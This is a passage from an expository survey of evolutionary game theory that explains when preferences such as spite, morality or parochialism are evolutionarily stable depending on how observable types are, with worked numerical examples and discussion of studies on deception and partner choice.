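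To exclude such cases, Tu and Juang define a strict union equilibrium, in which no group of players of any size can change its strategies without lowering the group's total payoff. Doing no favours fails this condition because a favour raises the total payoff of the giver and receiver by 1. If a favour lowered the giver's payoff by 2 and raised the receiver's by only 1, every group that did favours would lose in total, and doing none would be stable.

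Tu and Juang prove that every strict union equilibrium is stable, for any number of populations, but they acknowledge that the condition seems too strong. A strict union equilibrium must give the players the highest possible total payoff, and the upper wharf is stable without doing so. The outcome with faithful males and fast females also fails the condition, because a male could gain by philandering.

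### Preferences about who the other person is

The efficiency theorem assumes that people care only about what they and others do, not who the others are. Incumbents therefore keep treating handshake mutants like anyone else. The theorem no longer holds when Herold and Kuzmics allow preferences to depend on the opponent's type as well.

Suppose the biased sellers in the flour market bring 4.8 units when they meet their own kind from the other population, but want to ruin everyone else and so bring 12 units against them, which drives the price to zero. Matchers who enter both populations now earn nothing from incumbents, though they still earn 18 from each other. If matchers make up 1 percent of each population, they earn 0.18 on average, while the incumbents earn 11.40, so the matchers die out and the inefficient outcome survives.

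Herold and Kuzmics prove a general result of this kind for a single population playing a symmetric two-player game. Any outcome in which everyone uses the same strategy can be stable if it gives them more than the minmax payoff, the amount a player can guarantee however the opponent behaves. They add that the result extends easily to outcomes in which the two players act differently, if players can take their roles into account.

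The incumbents, whose type supports the outcome, have preferences that depend on whom they face. Their preferences towards each other make the chosen strategy the only symmetric equilibrium, but they want to minimize the material payoff of anyone else. Mutants therefore earn close to the minmax payoff, while incumbents earn more when matched with each other. This stability is stronger than Tu and Juang require, because every mutant earns strictly less than the incumbents and none can remain by earning the same.

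Punishing strangers cannot protect every outcome. In the stag hunt, anyone can catch a hare alone, so the minmax payoff is 1. Incumbents who hunt hare and hate strangers can't push a mutant's earnings below 1, which is what the incumbents earn. Mutants who hunt hare with incumbents and stag with each other still earn more than the incumbents. Visible preferences therefore rule out hunting hare even in this broader setting, but they no longer rule out most other inefficient outcomes.

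Dekel and colleagues had shown that earlier results about altruism and spite depended on which preferences the models allowed. Herold and Kuzmics show that the efficiency result also depends on this. They allow preferences about the opponent's type but otherwise keep Dekel and colleagues' model almost unchanged, and conclude that the approach then has almost no power to predict outcomes when types are visible.

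Experimental evidence supports allowing such preferences. Herold and Kuzmics cite a 2007 experiment by Gary Charness and David Levine, in which a worker's wage depended partly on what the firm intended to pay and partly on luck. Workers reacted differently to the same wage depending on whether it came from a low offer and good luck or a high offer and bad luck. This shows that people care about more than the outcome, although caring about intentions is very different from wanting to ruin every stranger.

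A miller who floods the market to ruin a stranger earns nothing that day. A more lenient miller could earn more when meeting strangers, but it fails in Herold and Kuzmics's model because it is a stranger too, and importers flood the market when they meet it. Importers therefore have to distinguish lenient millers from strict ones even when there are no strangers to be lenient to and both kinds act alike. Herold and Kuzmics reply that this distinction is no harder to see than any other if observability means that different types look different, as though people could see each other's genes. Their reply is consistent, but it makes the assumption of visible preferences much harder to believe when preferences spread by copying.

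Herold and Kuzmics also argue that preferences about outcomes alone are vulnerable to chance. In the town with two wharves, loyal carters might drift towards a type that acts the same but would do whatever a certain kind of boatman wanted, though no such boatman exists yet. If one then arrived, the carters would go to the lower wharf for him, and he would earn 6. This drift would not happen in a town whose members punish all strangers, because they would punish the new carters as soon as they appeared.

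## Which outcomes survive when preferences are hidden or only sometimes seen?

A visible bias raises a seller's profit because the rival responds to it. Suppose all importers and millers have a bias of 2.4, but nobody can tell one type from another. Everyone brings 4.8 units of flour and earns 11.52. A materialist importer who enters this market brings 3.6, the best reply to 4.8. Millers can't see the importer's type, so they still bring 4.8, the price is 3.60, and the materialist earns 12.96. If millers could see it, they would bring more flour and the materialist would earn only 10.24. Because types are hidden, new importers copy the materialist, and the bias becomes less common among them.

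### Why only Nash equilibria survive when types are hidden

When types are hidden (*p* = 0), people know how common each type is in the other population, but not which type they are facing. They therefore behave the same way towards everyone. Let *b* be the average behaviour of population 2. A member of population 1 with type *s* takes some action *a₁(s)* and earns

F₁(s) = π₁(a₁(s), b).

When types are hidden, everyone in population 1 faces the same *b*, whereas with visible types the opponent's action depended on *s*. A materialist chooses the action that earns the most against *b*, so no other type can earn more, however common each type is.

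Tu and Juang use the same reasoning to prove that a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. In a stable configuration, all types in a population earn the same. If the outcome were not a Nash equilibrium, one population could earn more by taking some other action. A mutant who always prefers that action would take it. If such mutants were rare enough, the other population would hardly change its behaviour, so the mutants would earn more than the incumbents.

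This rules out the outcome with faithful males and fast females, which visible preferences could support. A male who always philanders would earn 15 from females who think he is faithful.

Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2001 that stable outcomes must be Nash equilibria when a single population has hidden preferences. That year, Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo found that materialist preferences are stable in a wide range of settings, as long as the groups who play together are small relative to the population. Group size matters in a finite population because incumbents can meet a lone mutant but the mutant cannot meet itself. A mutant who harms everyone it meets can therefore do better relative to the incumbents even while lowering its own payoff.

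### Which equilibria survive?

Hidden preferences rule out very few Nash equilibria. Tu and Juang prove that each kind in the table is stable.

| Kind of equilibrium | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Anyone who deviates alone loses | Everyone uses the upper wharf |
| Completely mixed | Players take every action with some probability | Beaters and archers toss coins between stag and hare |
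| Unique | The game has no other equilibrium | Males are faithful five times in eight, females coy five times in six |
| Quasi-strict | Players take every action that is a best reply with some probability | In the town with an island wharf, people mix between the other two wharves |

In almost every game, all Nash equilibria are quasi-strict and therefore stable when preferences are hidden. The exceptions are games with exact ties between payoffs.

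Some of these equilibria are very inefficient. In the town with two wharves, carters could use the upper wharf two times in three and boatmen two times in five. Neither side can then gain by choosing differently, but more than half of the meetings fail. A carter earns 1.2 on average and a boatman 2, but each would earn 3 if both always used the upper wharf. This outcome would be unstable if preferences were visible.

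Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson concluded in 2011 that when preferences are hidden, the indirect approach describes evolution differently but gives no new results. Tu and Juang disagree, because people with inherited preferences, unlike people with inherited strategies, can adjust to mutants. For example, the coin-tossing equilibrium of the stag hunt was unstable for inherited strategies in a single population, because born stag hunters gained from meeting each other.

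Suppose that all beaters and archers are materialists who toss coins, and a tenth of the beaters become stag lovers. If the other beaters hunt stag four times in nine, half of all beaters still hunt stag. The archers have no reason to change, and everyone earns 1, including the stag lovers. The coin-tossing equilibrium is therefore stable by Tu and Juang's definition, which assumes that people settle on an equilibrium close to the old one.

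It is hard to see how people would reach that equilibrium. If archers noticed that slightly more than half of the beaters were hunting stag, they would all want to hunt stag too, and behaviour would move further from the coin toss. So, at least in this game, the new result depends on assuming that people settle near the equilibrium.

### When materialists cannot keep an outcome stable

Materialists never earn less than others when types are hidden, but a population of materialists can still be unstable. Tu and Juang show this with a game that has exact ties. Suppose a porter waits at either the east or the west door of a warehouse, and a carter normally arrives at the main gate, which the porter can reach from either door. Each then earns 1. A carter who goes to the east or west door instead earns nothing, and the porter earns 1 only if already waiting at that door.

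| | Main gate | East door | West door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Porter waits east** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Porter waits west** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The table lists the porter's payoff first. As long as every carter uses the main gate, materialist porters don't care where they wait. But if even one carter in a million insists on the west door, every materialist porter should wait there, and the same is true of the east door. So whatever the porters were doing before, some arbitrarily rare mutant can change their behaviour greatly, which Tu and Juang's definition of stability does not allow.

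Porters who love the east door and carters who insist on the main gate can keep the outcome stable. The porters stay put when mutants enter, and any carters who use a side door earn less than other carters and die out. People with these preferences earn no more than materialists, but they don't respond to every small change around them. The example depends on an exact tie, so it illustrates the difference between two ideas of stability more than a likely way for stubbornness to evolve.

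A few Nash equilibria are not stable under any preferences. Suppose two people each earn 1 if both turn up for work and nothing otherwise. Both staying at home is a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by turning up alone. But if a few mutants in each population always turn up, they earn 1 when they meet each other and lose nothing when they meet people who stay at home.

### When people sometimes recognise each other

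Most people can sometimes tell what others prefer. Tu and Juang, following Dekel and colleagues, suppose that each player sees the opponent's type with probability *p* and otherwise knows only how common each type is. One player may see the other's type without having their own seen, and neither knows whether the other has seen theirs.

A small chance of recognition can be enough to upset an equilibrium. Suppose that a weaver and a dyer each choose between careful and careless work. Careful work costs the worker 1 and is worth 2 to the other. If both are careless, each earns 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

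| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Careless** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Careless work by both is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is strict, so it is stable when types are hidden. Now let mutants enter both populations who are indifferent among all outcomes. They do careful work only when they recognise the other person as a mutant. When two mutants meet, there are four possibilities:

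- Both recognise each other, with probability *p*², and each earns 2.
- Only the weaver recognises the dyer, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the weaver earns 0 and the dyer 3.
- Only the dyer recognises the weaver, with the same probability, and the weaver earns 3 and the dyer 0.
- Neither recognises the other, with probability (1 − *p*)², and each earns 1.

On average, each mutant earns

2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p.

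Against incumbents, the mutants do careless work and earn 1, as the incumbents do. If mutants make up a share *ε* of each population, they average 1 + *εp* while incumbents earn 1, so mutual carelessness is unstable for every *p* above zero.

The advantage can be very small, however. If mutants start at 1 percent of each population and recognise each other once in a hundred meetings, they earn 0.01 percent more than incumbents. If a tenth of each population leaves every year, the mutants would take about 100,000 years to make up half of each population, compared with about 1,000 years if types were always visible.

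Careful work isn't stable either when recognition is rare. If everyone did careful work, a careless mutant would earn 3 from anyone who didn't recognise it. Even if everyone who recognised it responded with careless work, it would average 3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 3 − 2*p*, which is more than 2 whenever *p* is below one half. An outcome in which only one side is careful is unstable at any *p*, because the careful side earns nothing and a careless mutant on that side would earn at least 1. For *p* between zero and one half, this game therefore has no stable outcome in which everyone in a population behaves the same way.

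### Why some bad outcomes survive almost perfect visibility

Imperfect recognition can also protect an inefficient outcome. In a second town, a carter earns 5 at either wharf, while a boatman earns 5 at the upper wharf and 10 at the lower. As before, both earn nothing if they go to different wharves. Everyone is loyal to the upper wharf.

If types are always visible, mutants upset this outcome through a secret handshake. They use the lower wharf only with each other, which helps the boatmen and leaves the carters no worse off.

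If *p* is below 1, the mutants sometimes fail to recognise each other. A mutant who doesn't know whom it is meeting has to go to the upper wharf, because almost everyone else goes there. When only one of two mutants recognises the other, they go to different wharves and earn nothing. A mutant carter's average earnings with mutant boatmen are therefore

5p² + 5(1 − p)² = 5 − 10p(1 − p),

which is less than 5 for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Mutant carters can't make up this loss, because a successful meeting at the lower wharf pays them no more than usual. They die out, and the mutant boatmen then have nobody to meet there. Tu and Juang show that no other behaviour helps the mutants, so the worse equilibrium is stable at every *p* below 1.

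When *p* is close to 1, this stability preserves the use of the upper wharf but can let mutants replace many of the loyal boatmen. With *p* at 0.99, a mutant carter averages 4.90 with mutant boatmen, only slightly less than 5, while a mutant boatman averages 9.80 with mutant carters. If both mutant groups start at 1 percent and newcomers choose mentors in proportion to earnings, the mutant carters eventually disappear and everyone uses the upper wharf again, but by then about 39 percent of the boatmen are mutants.

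The outcome would also be unstable if the lower wharf paid carters even slightly more than the upper. If it paid 5.1 instead of 5, mutant carters would gain whenever *p* exceeded 100/101, or about 99 percent.

In the stag hunt, the threshold lies between these extremes. Suppose incumbents love hunting hare, and mutants hunt stag only when they recognise each other. Two mutants who meet then get an average payoff of 1 − *p* + 2*p*², which exceeds the incumbents' payoff of 1 only if *p* is above one half.

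| Inefficient outcome | Mutants' average with each other | Incumbents earn | Mutants succeed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless work | 1 + p | 1 | p > 0 |
| Hunting hare | 1 − p + 2p² | 1 | p > ½ |
| Upper wharf in the second town (carters) | 5 − 10p + 10p² | 5 | p = 1 |

In the last row, mutant carters only match the incumbents at *p* = 1, but that is enough because the mutant boatmen gain. The thresholds differ because the effect of one-sided recognition varies between the games. A weaver who alone recognises a dyer loses 1 but gives the dyer 2, so together they still gain 1. A beater who hunts stag alone loses a hare, and the archer gains nothing. At the wharves, if only one person recognises the other, both lose everything they would have earned.

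### Which results are robust?

Tu and Juang consider outcomes in which nobody randomises. They compare the results for visible and hidden types with the results when *p* is slightly below 1 or slightly above 0. The table covers the two-population case.

| Observability | A stable outcome must be | Sure to be stable |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Pareto efficient | Efficient strict equilibria |
| Just below 1 | An outcome that no other improves on for both players | Efficient strict equilibria |
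| Just above 0 | A Nash equilibrium | Efficient strict equilibria |
| p = 0 | A Nash equilibrium | All strict equilibria |

An efficient strict equilibrium is stable at every *p*, which covers both wharves in the original town. With more than two populations, strict union equilibria are also stable at every *p*. When *p* is below 1, an outcome can be stable without being Pareto efficient, as the second town shows. But an inefficient strict equilibrium may stop being stable as soon as *p* rises above 0, as the weavers and dyers show.

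These results assume that people sometimes fail to see a type but never mistake it for another. Tu and Juang cite a 2017 model by Pardo in which people can misread types. In that model, all strict equilibria are stable if the readings are unreliable enough.

In the example of the weavers and dyers, suppose that a mutant mistakes one incumbent in a hundred for another mutant and does careful work for them. This lowers the mutant's average payoff by 0.01 per meeting, since most meetings are with incumbents. If mutants recognise each other one time in ten, they earn more than incumbents only when they make up more than about 11 percent of each population, so carelessness survives below that share.

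### When like meets like

Cooperation can evolve even when people can't recognize each other's preferences, if those with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) study this for hidden preferences in a single population, using an index of assortativity, *σ*. For a rare mutant, *σ* is the probability of meeting another mutant. It is zero under random matching and one half between siblings, because a rare type usually comes from only one parent, who passes it to each child with probability one half.

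Suppose that incumbents use strategy *y* and rare mutants use *x*. A mutant meets another mutant with probability *σ* and an incumbent otherwise, so it earns

(1 − σ)·π(x, y) + σ·π(x, x).

Alger and Weibull find that evolution favours people whose own goal has the same form. They call such a person *homo moralis*, with the subjective utility function

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x).

The first term is the person's material payoff. The second is what the person would earn if the other person did the same. Alger and Weibull compare this second term to Kant's rule of acting only on principles one could want everyone to follow. The weight *κ*, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality.

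The stable degree of morality is *κ* = *σ*. Incumbents with this weight choose the strategy that would earn the most for a rare mutant, so a mutant can do no better than they do. Alger and Weibull prove that these incumbents are stable against every type that behaves differently, if the incumbents have only one best reply to their own strategy. They also prove that any other type is unstable if it leads to a single strategy that incumbents with *κ* = *σ* would not play, provided mutants can have any preference.

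With random matching, *σ* is zero and the stable type is a materialist, as in the earlier results for hidden preferences. When *σ* is positive, materialists do equally well if nobody's payoff depends on what the other person does, because the moral choice is then also the selfish one. In most other games with a positive *σ*, they do worse.

The dilemma of careful and careless work shows how much morality cooperation requires. Imagine that two weavers from one population finish each other's cloth, with the same payoffs as before. If one is careful with probability *x* and the other with probability *y*, the first earns 1 − *x* + 2*y*. *Homo moralis* therefore maximises

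(1 − κ)(1 − x + 2y) + κ(1 + x).

Raising *x* by one unit changes this by 2*κ* − 1, so *homo moralis* always does careful work if *κ* is above one half and never does if it is below. At exactly one half, the value for siblings, both choices are equally good. This condition is the same as the biologist William Hamilton's rule that helping relatives evolves if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost, with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1.

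The threshold depends on the payoffs, and cooperation can rise gradually with *κ*. In a draft of *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) analyzed a dilemma that pays 5 each for mutual cooperation and 3 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 7 and the cooperator 2. People start to cooperate when *κ* exceeds one quarter and always cooperate when it is two thirds or more. Siblings, with *κ* at one half, would cooperate two thirds of the time.

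Morality in this sense differs from altruism, although both can lead to careful work in the weavers' dilemma, where an altruist does careful work if they value the other's payoff at more than half of their own. In the stag hunt they lead to different choices. An altruist who expects the other person to hunt hare also hunts hare, because hunting stag alone would help neither of them. *Homo moralis* with *κ* above one half hunts stag even then, because the moral part of hunting stag is worth 2*κ*, which is more than the 1 that hunting hare would earn whatever the other person did.

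### What can assortment mean between two populations?

A weaver who works only with dyers never meets another weaver, so the probability of meeting one's own type is zero. The term *π(x, x)* may not make sense either, because weavers and dyers can have different actions. Alger and Weibull avoid the problem by using Selten's device of assigning roles at random, as do Ayoubi and Thurm (2017) in *Heterogeneous evolutionary stable population under assortative matching*. A strategy then specifies what to do in each role, so a person can ask what would happen if the other player followed the same strategy.

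Suppose that everyone in the town with two wharves works half the year as a carter and half as a boatman. Two people who always use the lower wharf average 4 with each other, while everyone else uses the upper wharf and earns 3. If types are hidden, a rare mutant who always uses the lower wharf meets another such mutant with probability *σ* and otherwise earns nothing, so the mutant averages 4*σ*. The upper wharf is therefore unstable if *σ* exceeds three quarters.

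When roles are permanent, assortment has to link a type in one population with a type in the other. For example, a congregation might send some members into weaving and others into dyeing, and they might prefer to do business with each other. Alger and Weibull's theorem does not cover this case, but the calculation for careful work is similar. A rare careful weaver who meets a careful dyer with probability *σ* earns 2*σ*, as does a careful dyer who meets a careful weaver with the same probability. Both types spread if *σ* is above one half.

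But these two probabilities can differ, because the same meetings between careful weavers and careful dyers may be spread over more people in one trade than in the other. If careful weavers are twice as common as careful dyers, they can have at most half of their meetings with careful dyers, even if the congregation's members work with outsiders only when they have to. Careful weavers then gain nothing over careless ones. Congregations that sent very unequal numbers into the two trades would find it hard to sustain careful work this way.

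Assortment between permanent roles also doesn't favour the outcome with the highest total payoff for the pair. Suppose the town's carters and boatmen keep their roles, and mutants on both sides always use the lower wharf. A mutant boatman earns 6*σ*, which can exceed the usual 3, but a mutant carter earns 2*σ*, which is less than 3 even if mutants meet only each other. The mutant carters therefore die out.

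### When people choose their partners

Members of a congregation who prefer each other's company choose whom to meet, so their preferences help determine *σ*. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, model this choice for a single population and symmetric games. They assume that people keep changing partners until no two of them would both prefer to leave their current partners for each other. Partners can also coordinate with a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, as long as both want to follow it.

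Suppose any two people can run a ferry together. If one steers and the other rows, the steerer earns 6 and the rower earns 2. If both row, each earns 3, and if both try to steer, each earns 1. The highest total is 8, and partners who toss a coin for the roles average 4 each.

People who care only about the pair's total can do badly here. They are content to row for someone who always steers, since the total is still 8, even though they earn 2 and their partner earns 6. Materialists would insist on a fair share of the ferry's earnings, but in the weavers' dilemma, two materialists would both be careless and earn 1 each.

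Wang and Wu find two kinds of preferences that avoid both problems when types are visible. In every stable arrangement of partners, people with either kind earn at least as much on average as people of any rival type, however common that type is.

- Morally constrained selfish people want their own material payoff, but only if the pair's total is as high as possible. Otherwise they get no utility.
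- Parochial efficient people want the highest total for the pair, but only if their partner is of their own type. They get no utility from working with anyone else.

Two morally constrained people who each earned less than 4 from the ferry could leave their partners, work together and toss a coin for the roles, so morally constrained people average at least 4. No pair earns more than 8, so no rival type can average more than 4. Parochial people also average 4, because they work only with each other and always earn 8 as a pair.

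Neither kind of preference is a weighted average like that of *homo moralis*. Wang and Wu report that whatever fixed weights a type puts on its own payoff and on the total, it does worse than a rival in some game.

When types are hidden, only the parochial type keeps its advantage in every game. People see each other's labels and know how common each type is among people with each label. A morally constrained person who earns 2 by rowing may want to find a fairer partner, but whoever accepts the offer might be someone who always steers, regardless of the coin toss. If the toss then assigns steering to the morally constrained person, both steer, the pair earns only 2 in total, and the morally constrained person gets no utility. This risk can keep morally constrained people in bad partnerships. Parochial people already get no utility from a partner of another type, so they lose nothing by trying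 someone else.

As parochial people look for their own kind, the labels become more informative. In every stable arrangement, people work only with others who have the same label, and every group that might include parochial people plays efficiently. Two parochial weavers would therefore do careful work for each other, whereas everyone would be careless if preferences were hidden and people were matched at random.

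The model assumes that people lose nothing by finding a new partner, and that they can care about a partner's type without seeing it. Both assumptions help the parochial type. If weavers lost a season's work with every change of partner, one who got no satisfaction from the present partner might still switch, but would earn less than weavers who stayed.

Wang and Wu's proof also depends on partners being able to exchange roles. A carter who earns 2 at the lower wharf can't toss a coin with a boatman for the boatman's 6, but can look for a boatman willing to use the upper wharf, where the carter earns 3. If carters are scarce, boatmen who insist on the lower wharf may find no partner and earn nothing, but if boatmen are scarce, carters may have to accept 2 or go without work. So when roles are permanent, partner choice would probably favour the preferences that suit the scarcer side.

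## Can others really read your preferences, and why inherit preferences at all?

An importer with a visible bias of 3 towards selling earns 18 instead of 16, because the miller responds by bringing only 3 units of flour. A materialist who only appeared to have this bias would earn 20.25 by bringing 4.5 units against the miller's 3.

Larry Samuelson raised this objection in 2001. In *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, Samuelson (2004) argues that whenever people's preferences differ from their material payoffs, a mutant can gain by showing the outward signs of those preferences while still caring only about material payoffs.

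Such mimics gradually destroy the signal they exploit. Suppose that a share *m* of the importers who look biased are mimics, and that millers know *m* but can't tell who is genuine. A materialist miller then brings 3 + *m* units against anyone who looks biased. Genuine importers earn

(6 − m/2)(3 − m/2),

and mimics always earn 2.25 more. Once *m* passes about 46 percent, genuine importers earn less than the 16 that an open materialist earns. Mimics keep spreading until the signs mean nothing and everyone earns 16.

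The mimics would fail if the pretence lowered their payoff by more than 2.25. Robson and Samuelson argued in 2011 that theorists can't just assume such a loss, because signs of feeling, such as a tightening of the lips, are also products of evolution. They considered the indirect approach incomplete until it could explain how preferences, the signs of preferences and people's reactions to those signs evolve together.

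### When the ability to deceive also evolves

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) takes a first step towards such a model. Each person inherits a utility function and a level of skill at deception. Level 1 carries no penalty, and each higher level carries a larger one. If people learn their types from mentors, the penalty is what they lose by practising deception instead of other useful skills.

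What people see depends on their levels:

- Two people of the same level see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.
- If their levels differ, the more skilled person has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses a best reply to this false belief.
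- If the deception fails, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium, as equals do.

This is an extreme form of deception, because victims never learn to discount what they hear. Heller and Mohlin defend the assumption by arguing that every deceiver tells a different story, so nobody hears enough similar stories to learn how far to trust them.

Suppose that people from a single population face the dilemma of careful and careless work. Everyone is at level 1, does careful work and earns 2. A deceiver who does careless work for a careful partner earns 3, a gain of 1. If level *n* costs *kₙ* and deceives a level-1 person with probability *qₙ*, a rare deceiver can average 2 + *qₙ* − *kₙ*. This is more than 2 if *kₙ*/*qₙ* is below 1. Heller and Mohlin call the lowest such ratio the effective cost of deception:

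c = min kₙ/qₙ, taken over all levels above 1.

For example, if level 2 lowers fitness by 0.3 and succeeds half the time, the ratio is 0.6 and deceivers spread. If it succeeds only a quarter of the time, the ratio is 1.2 and they die out.

Heller and Mohlin prove that careful work is stable exactly when the gain from deviating is at most *c*. The same holds for the outcome with the highest total payoff in almost any symmetric game, provided both players take the same action in it and each has an action that would keep the other's payoff below what they get in that outcome. Everyone in the stable configuration is at level 1, because skill at deception is useless when everyone behaves the same way.

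Even when deception is easy, a population in which everyone works carelessly isn't stable, because mutants of equal skill could still succeed through a secret handshake. This dilemma therefore has no stable configuration when *c* is below 1. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such populations cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods when people of different skill levels coexist and often play inefficiently.

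These results depend on equals seeing each other's preferences. In an earlier version of the paper, Heller and Mohlin (2015) also assumed that equals cannot see them, and found that every strict equilibrium was stable, including inefficient ones such as mutual carelessness. In the final version, they also let people who are not deceived see each other's types only with probability *p*. For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, games like the Prisoner's Dilemma have no stable configuration, however costly deception is. So the model explains when someone can hide their preferences from a less skilled person, but assumes that equals can see them.

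Heller and Mohlin handle unequal roles by assigning them at random, as Selten did. If roles are permanent, we need to compare the gain from deception with its cost separately in each population. For example, where males are faithful and females fast, a male who could philander while passing as faithful would earn 15 instead of 5. The outcome would be unstable if males could do this at an effective cost below 10, even if females could never deceive anyone.

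### How deceivers and their victims can coexist

In some games, different levels of skill can persist together. Heller and Mohlin's example is rock-paper-scissors, in which the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Suppose everyone is a materialist and a more skilled player always deceives a less skilled one, making the victim play rock and then playing paper. Players of equal skill choose at random and average 0. If levels 2, 3 and 4 reduce a player's payoff by 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, the following mix is stable.

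| Level | Share of population | Average from play | Cost of skill | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 |

Level-3 players win more often, but the burden of their skill exactly offsets what they gain from it. A level-4 player would beat everyone and still end up with −1.1. If nobody knew how to deceive, everyone would average 0, but a level-2 mutant could then earn 0.3, so the skill would spread.

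The mix in this example requires one player's gain to exactly match the other's loss, so slightly different payoffs would rule it out. Heller and Mohlin find a more robust mix in a game where a player gains by being aggressive toward a peaceful opponent, if preferences can depend on the opponent's type. Players cooperate with their own type and exploit those less skilled than themselves. This mix can persist if the exploiter gains more than the victim loses.

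### Can strangers tell who will cooperate?

How well people can read each other is partly an empirical question. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race between the ability to read others and the ability to mislead them, in which one ability could come out ahead or neither could.

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran a classic experiment on this in 1993. Groups of three talked for half an hour and could make promises that nobody could enforce. Each person then played a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices. The dollar payoffs matched those for careful and careless work.

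About 74 percent of choices were cooperative. Participants were right 81 percent of the time when they predicted cooperation and 57 percent of the time when they predicted defection, although only 26 percent of choices were defections. About 76 percent of all predictions were correct. Someone who always predicted cooperation would have been right about 74 percent of the time, but would never have spotted a defector. The participants spotted about 40 percent of defections and wrongly suspected about 11 percent of cooperators.

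This may not be accurate enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose nearly everyone does careful work unless they suspect the other person of carelessness, and they judge people as accurately as the participants did. Careful types then receive careful work 89 percent of the time, and careless types 60 percent of the time. With the experiment's payoffs, careful types average about 1.9 and careless types about 2.2, so carelessness spreads. Careful types would do better only if careful work, which costs the person doing it 1, were worth more than about 3 to the other person instead of 2.

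Later studies support the basic finding. Jeannette Brosig replicated it even after excluding predictions about people who had said they would defect. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three new studies, reanalysed data from all known replications, and confirmed that people predict each other's choices better than chance after a brief interaction. They point out that much other evidence on social judgement comes from situations where people have little reason to deceive. In these experiments, participants knew the game was coming and could gain by appearing trustworthy.

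But predicting one choice is easier than reading a preference. A miller who responds to an importer's bias needs to know how strong the bias is, and a bargainer facing an angry seller needs to know what the seller would do after a low offer. A participant who heard a sincere promise could correctly predict cooperation without knowing either kind of thing.

### Why not inherit a fixed response?

Even if preferences are visible, people could inherit something simpler, such as a fixed output. A materialist miller who meets an importer with a bias of 3 cuts output to 3 units and earns 9. A miller who always brought 4 units, whatever the importer wanted, would earn 10. Against such a miller, the bias would no longer raise the importer's earnings, just as when types are hidden. Most indirect models exclude this miller by assuming that everyone chooses a best reply according to their own preferences.

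Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton remove this restriction in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. In their single-population model, some people have a fixed action. Others are materialists, or altruistic or spiteful to some degree, and choose best replies. Each player knows the other's fixed action or preferences before choosing.

In the flour market, this makes two outcomes stable, meaning that mutants can tie with the incumbents but not beat them. In one, everyone is spiteful to the degree of one third and brings 4.5 units. In the other, everyone always brings 4 units, as two materialists would. Spite loses its special status because a seller who always brings 4.5 units earns as much among spiteful sellers as they do.

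If working out a best reply reduces a seller's payoff even slightly, only the fixed rule of bringing 4 units is stable. Sellers who always bring 4.5 do as well as spiteful sellers without the effort, so they replace the spiteful ones. But the best reply to 4.5 is 3.75, so always bringing 4.5 isn't stable either. Only 4 is the best reply to itself, so the objection succeeds in a single game.

DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that people play many games. They assume that each different action a person has to remember costs an amount *r*. A person guided by preferences remembers only one number, the weight on the other's payoff, but pays an extra cost *h* for working out best replies. With *K* different actions to remember, the costs are

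fixed responses: K·r,

a preference: r + h.

The preference lowers payoffs less than fixed responses do if *h* is less than (*K* − 1)·*r*. Fixed responses may still do better overall if fitting each one to its game raises payoffs enough to make up the difference.

Suppose the price of flour is 12, 16 or 20 minus total output, depending on the season. Sellers whose degree of spite is one third bring 4.5, 6 or 7.5 units. A seller with fixed responses has to remember all three quantities, whereas the same degree of spite works in every season. A taste for selling adapts less well, because its stable strength would be 2.4, 3.2 or 4 depending on the season.

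DiGiovanni and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with two games that could differ in whether actions were complements or substitutes, and how strongly. They set *h* at 0.00001 and raised *r* until the population almost always ended up guided by preferences. This typically took an *r* of 0.001 to 0.002, which is at least a hundred times *h* but less than 2 percent of what two materialists would earn in these games. They argue that this ratio is plausible because people develop a general ability to reason only once, but have to learn a response for every new situation and recognise when to use it.

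Preferences did not always prevail. One fixed action was enough for both games when they were nearly identical or when one made up only 1 in 20,000 encounters. If the penalty for remembering an action was too small, the population played the materialist equilibrium or alternated between materialists and people with fixed responses to them.

A single preference can also be wrong for some of the games it covers. When half the games had complements and half had equally strong substitutes, people became mildly altruistic in both kinds, even though evolution would have favoured spite if all the games had had substitutes.

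Complexity costs also weaken the secret handshake, because mutants must recognise each other and switch between two ways of behaving. In the dilemma of careful and careless work with visible types, mutants who make up a share *ε* of each population have an average payoff only *ε* higher than the careless incumbents, before complexity costs. If the handshake lowers payoffs by 0.02 more than fixed carelessness does, the mutants fail unless they make up more than 2 percent of each population. A small complexity cost can therefore stabilise an inefficient outcome, which also undermines Heller and Mohlin's argument for efficiency.

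DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that people can see each other's preferences, so their reply doesn't answer Samuelson's objection. Their reply is also weaker for people with permanent roles, who may face fewer kinds of games. A miller who sells the same flour to the same market every week could manage with one number instead of preferences.

### Preferences that nobody needs to see

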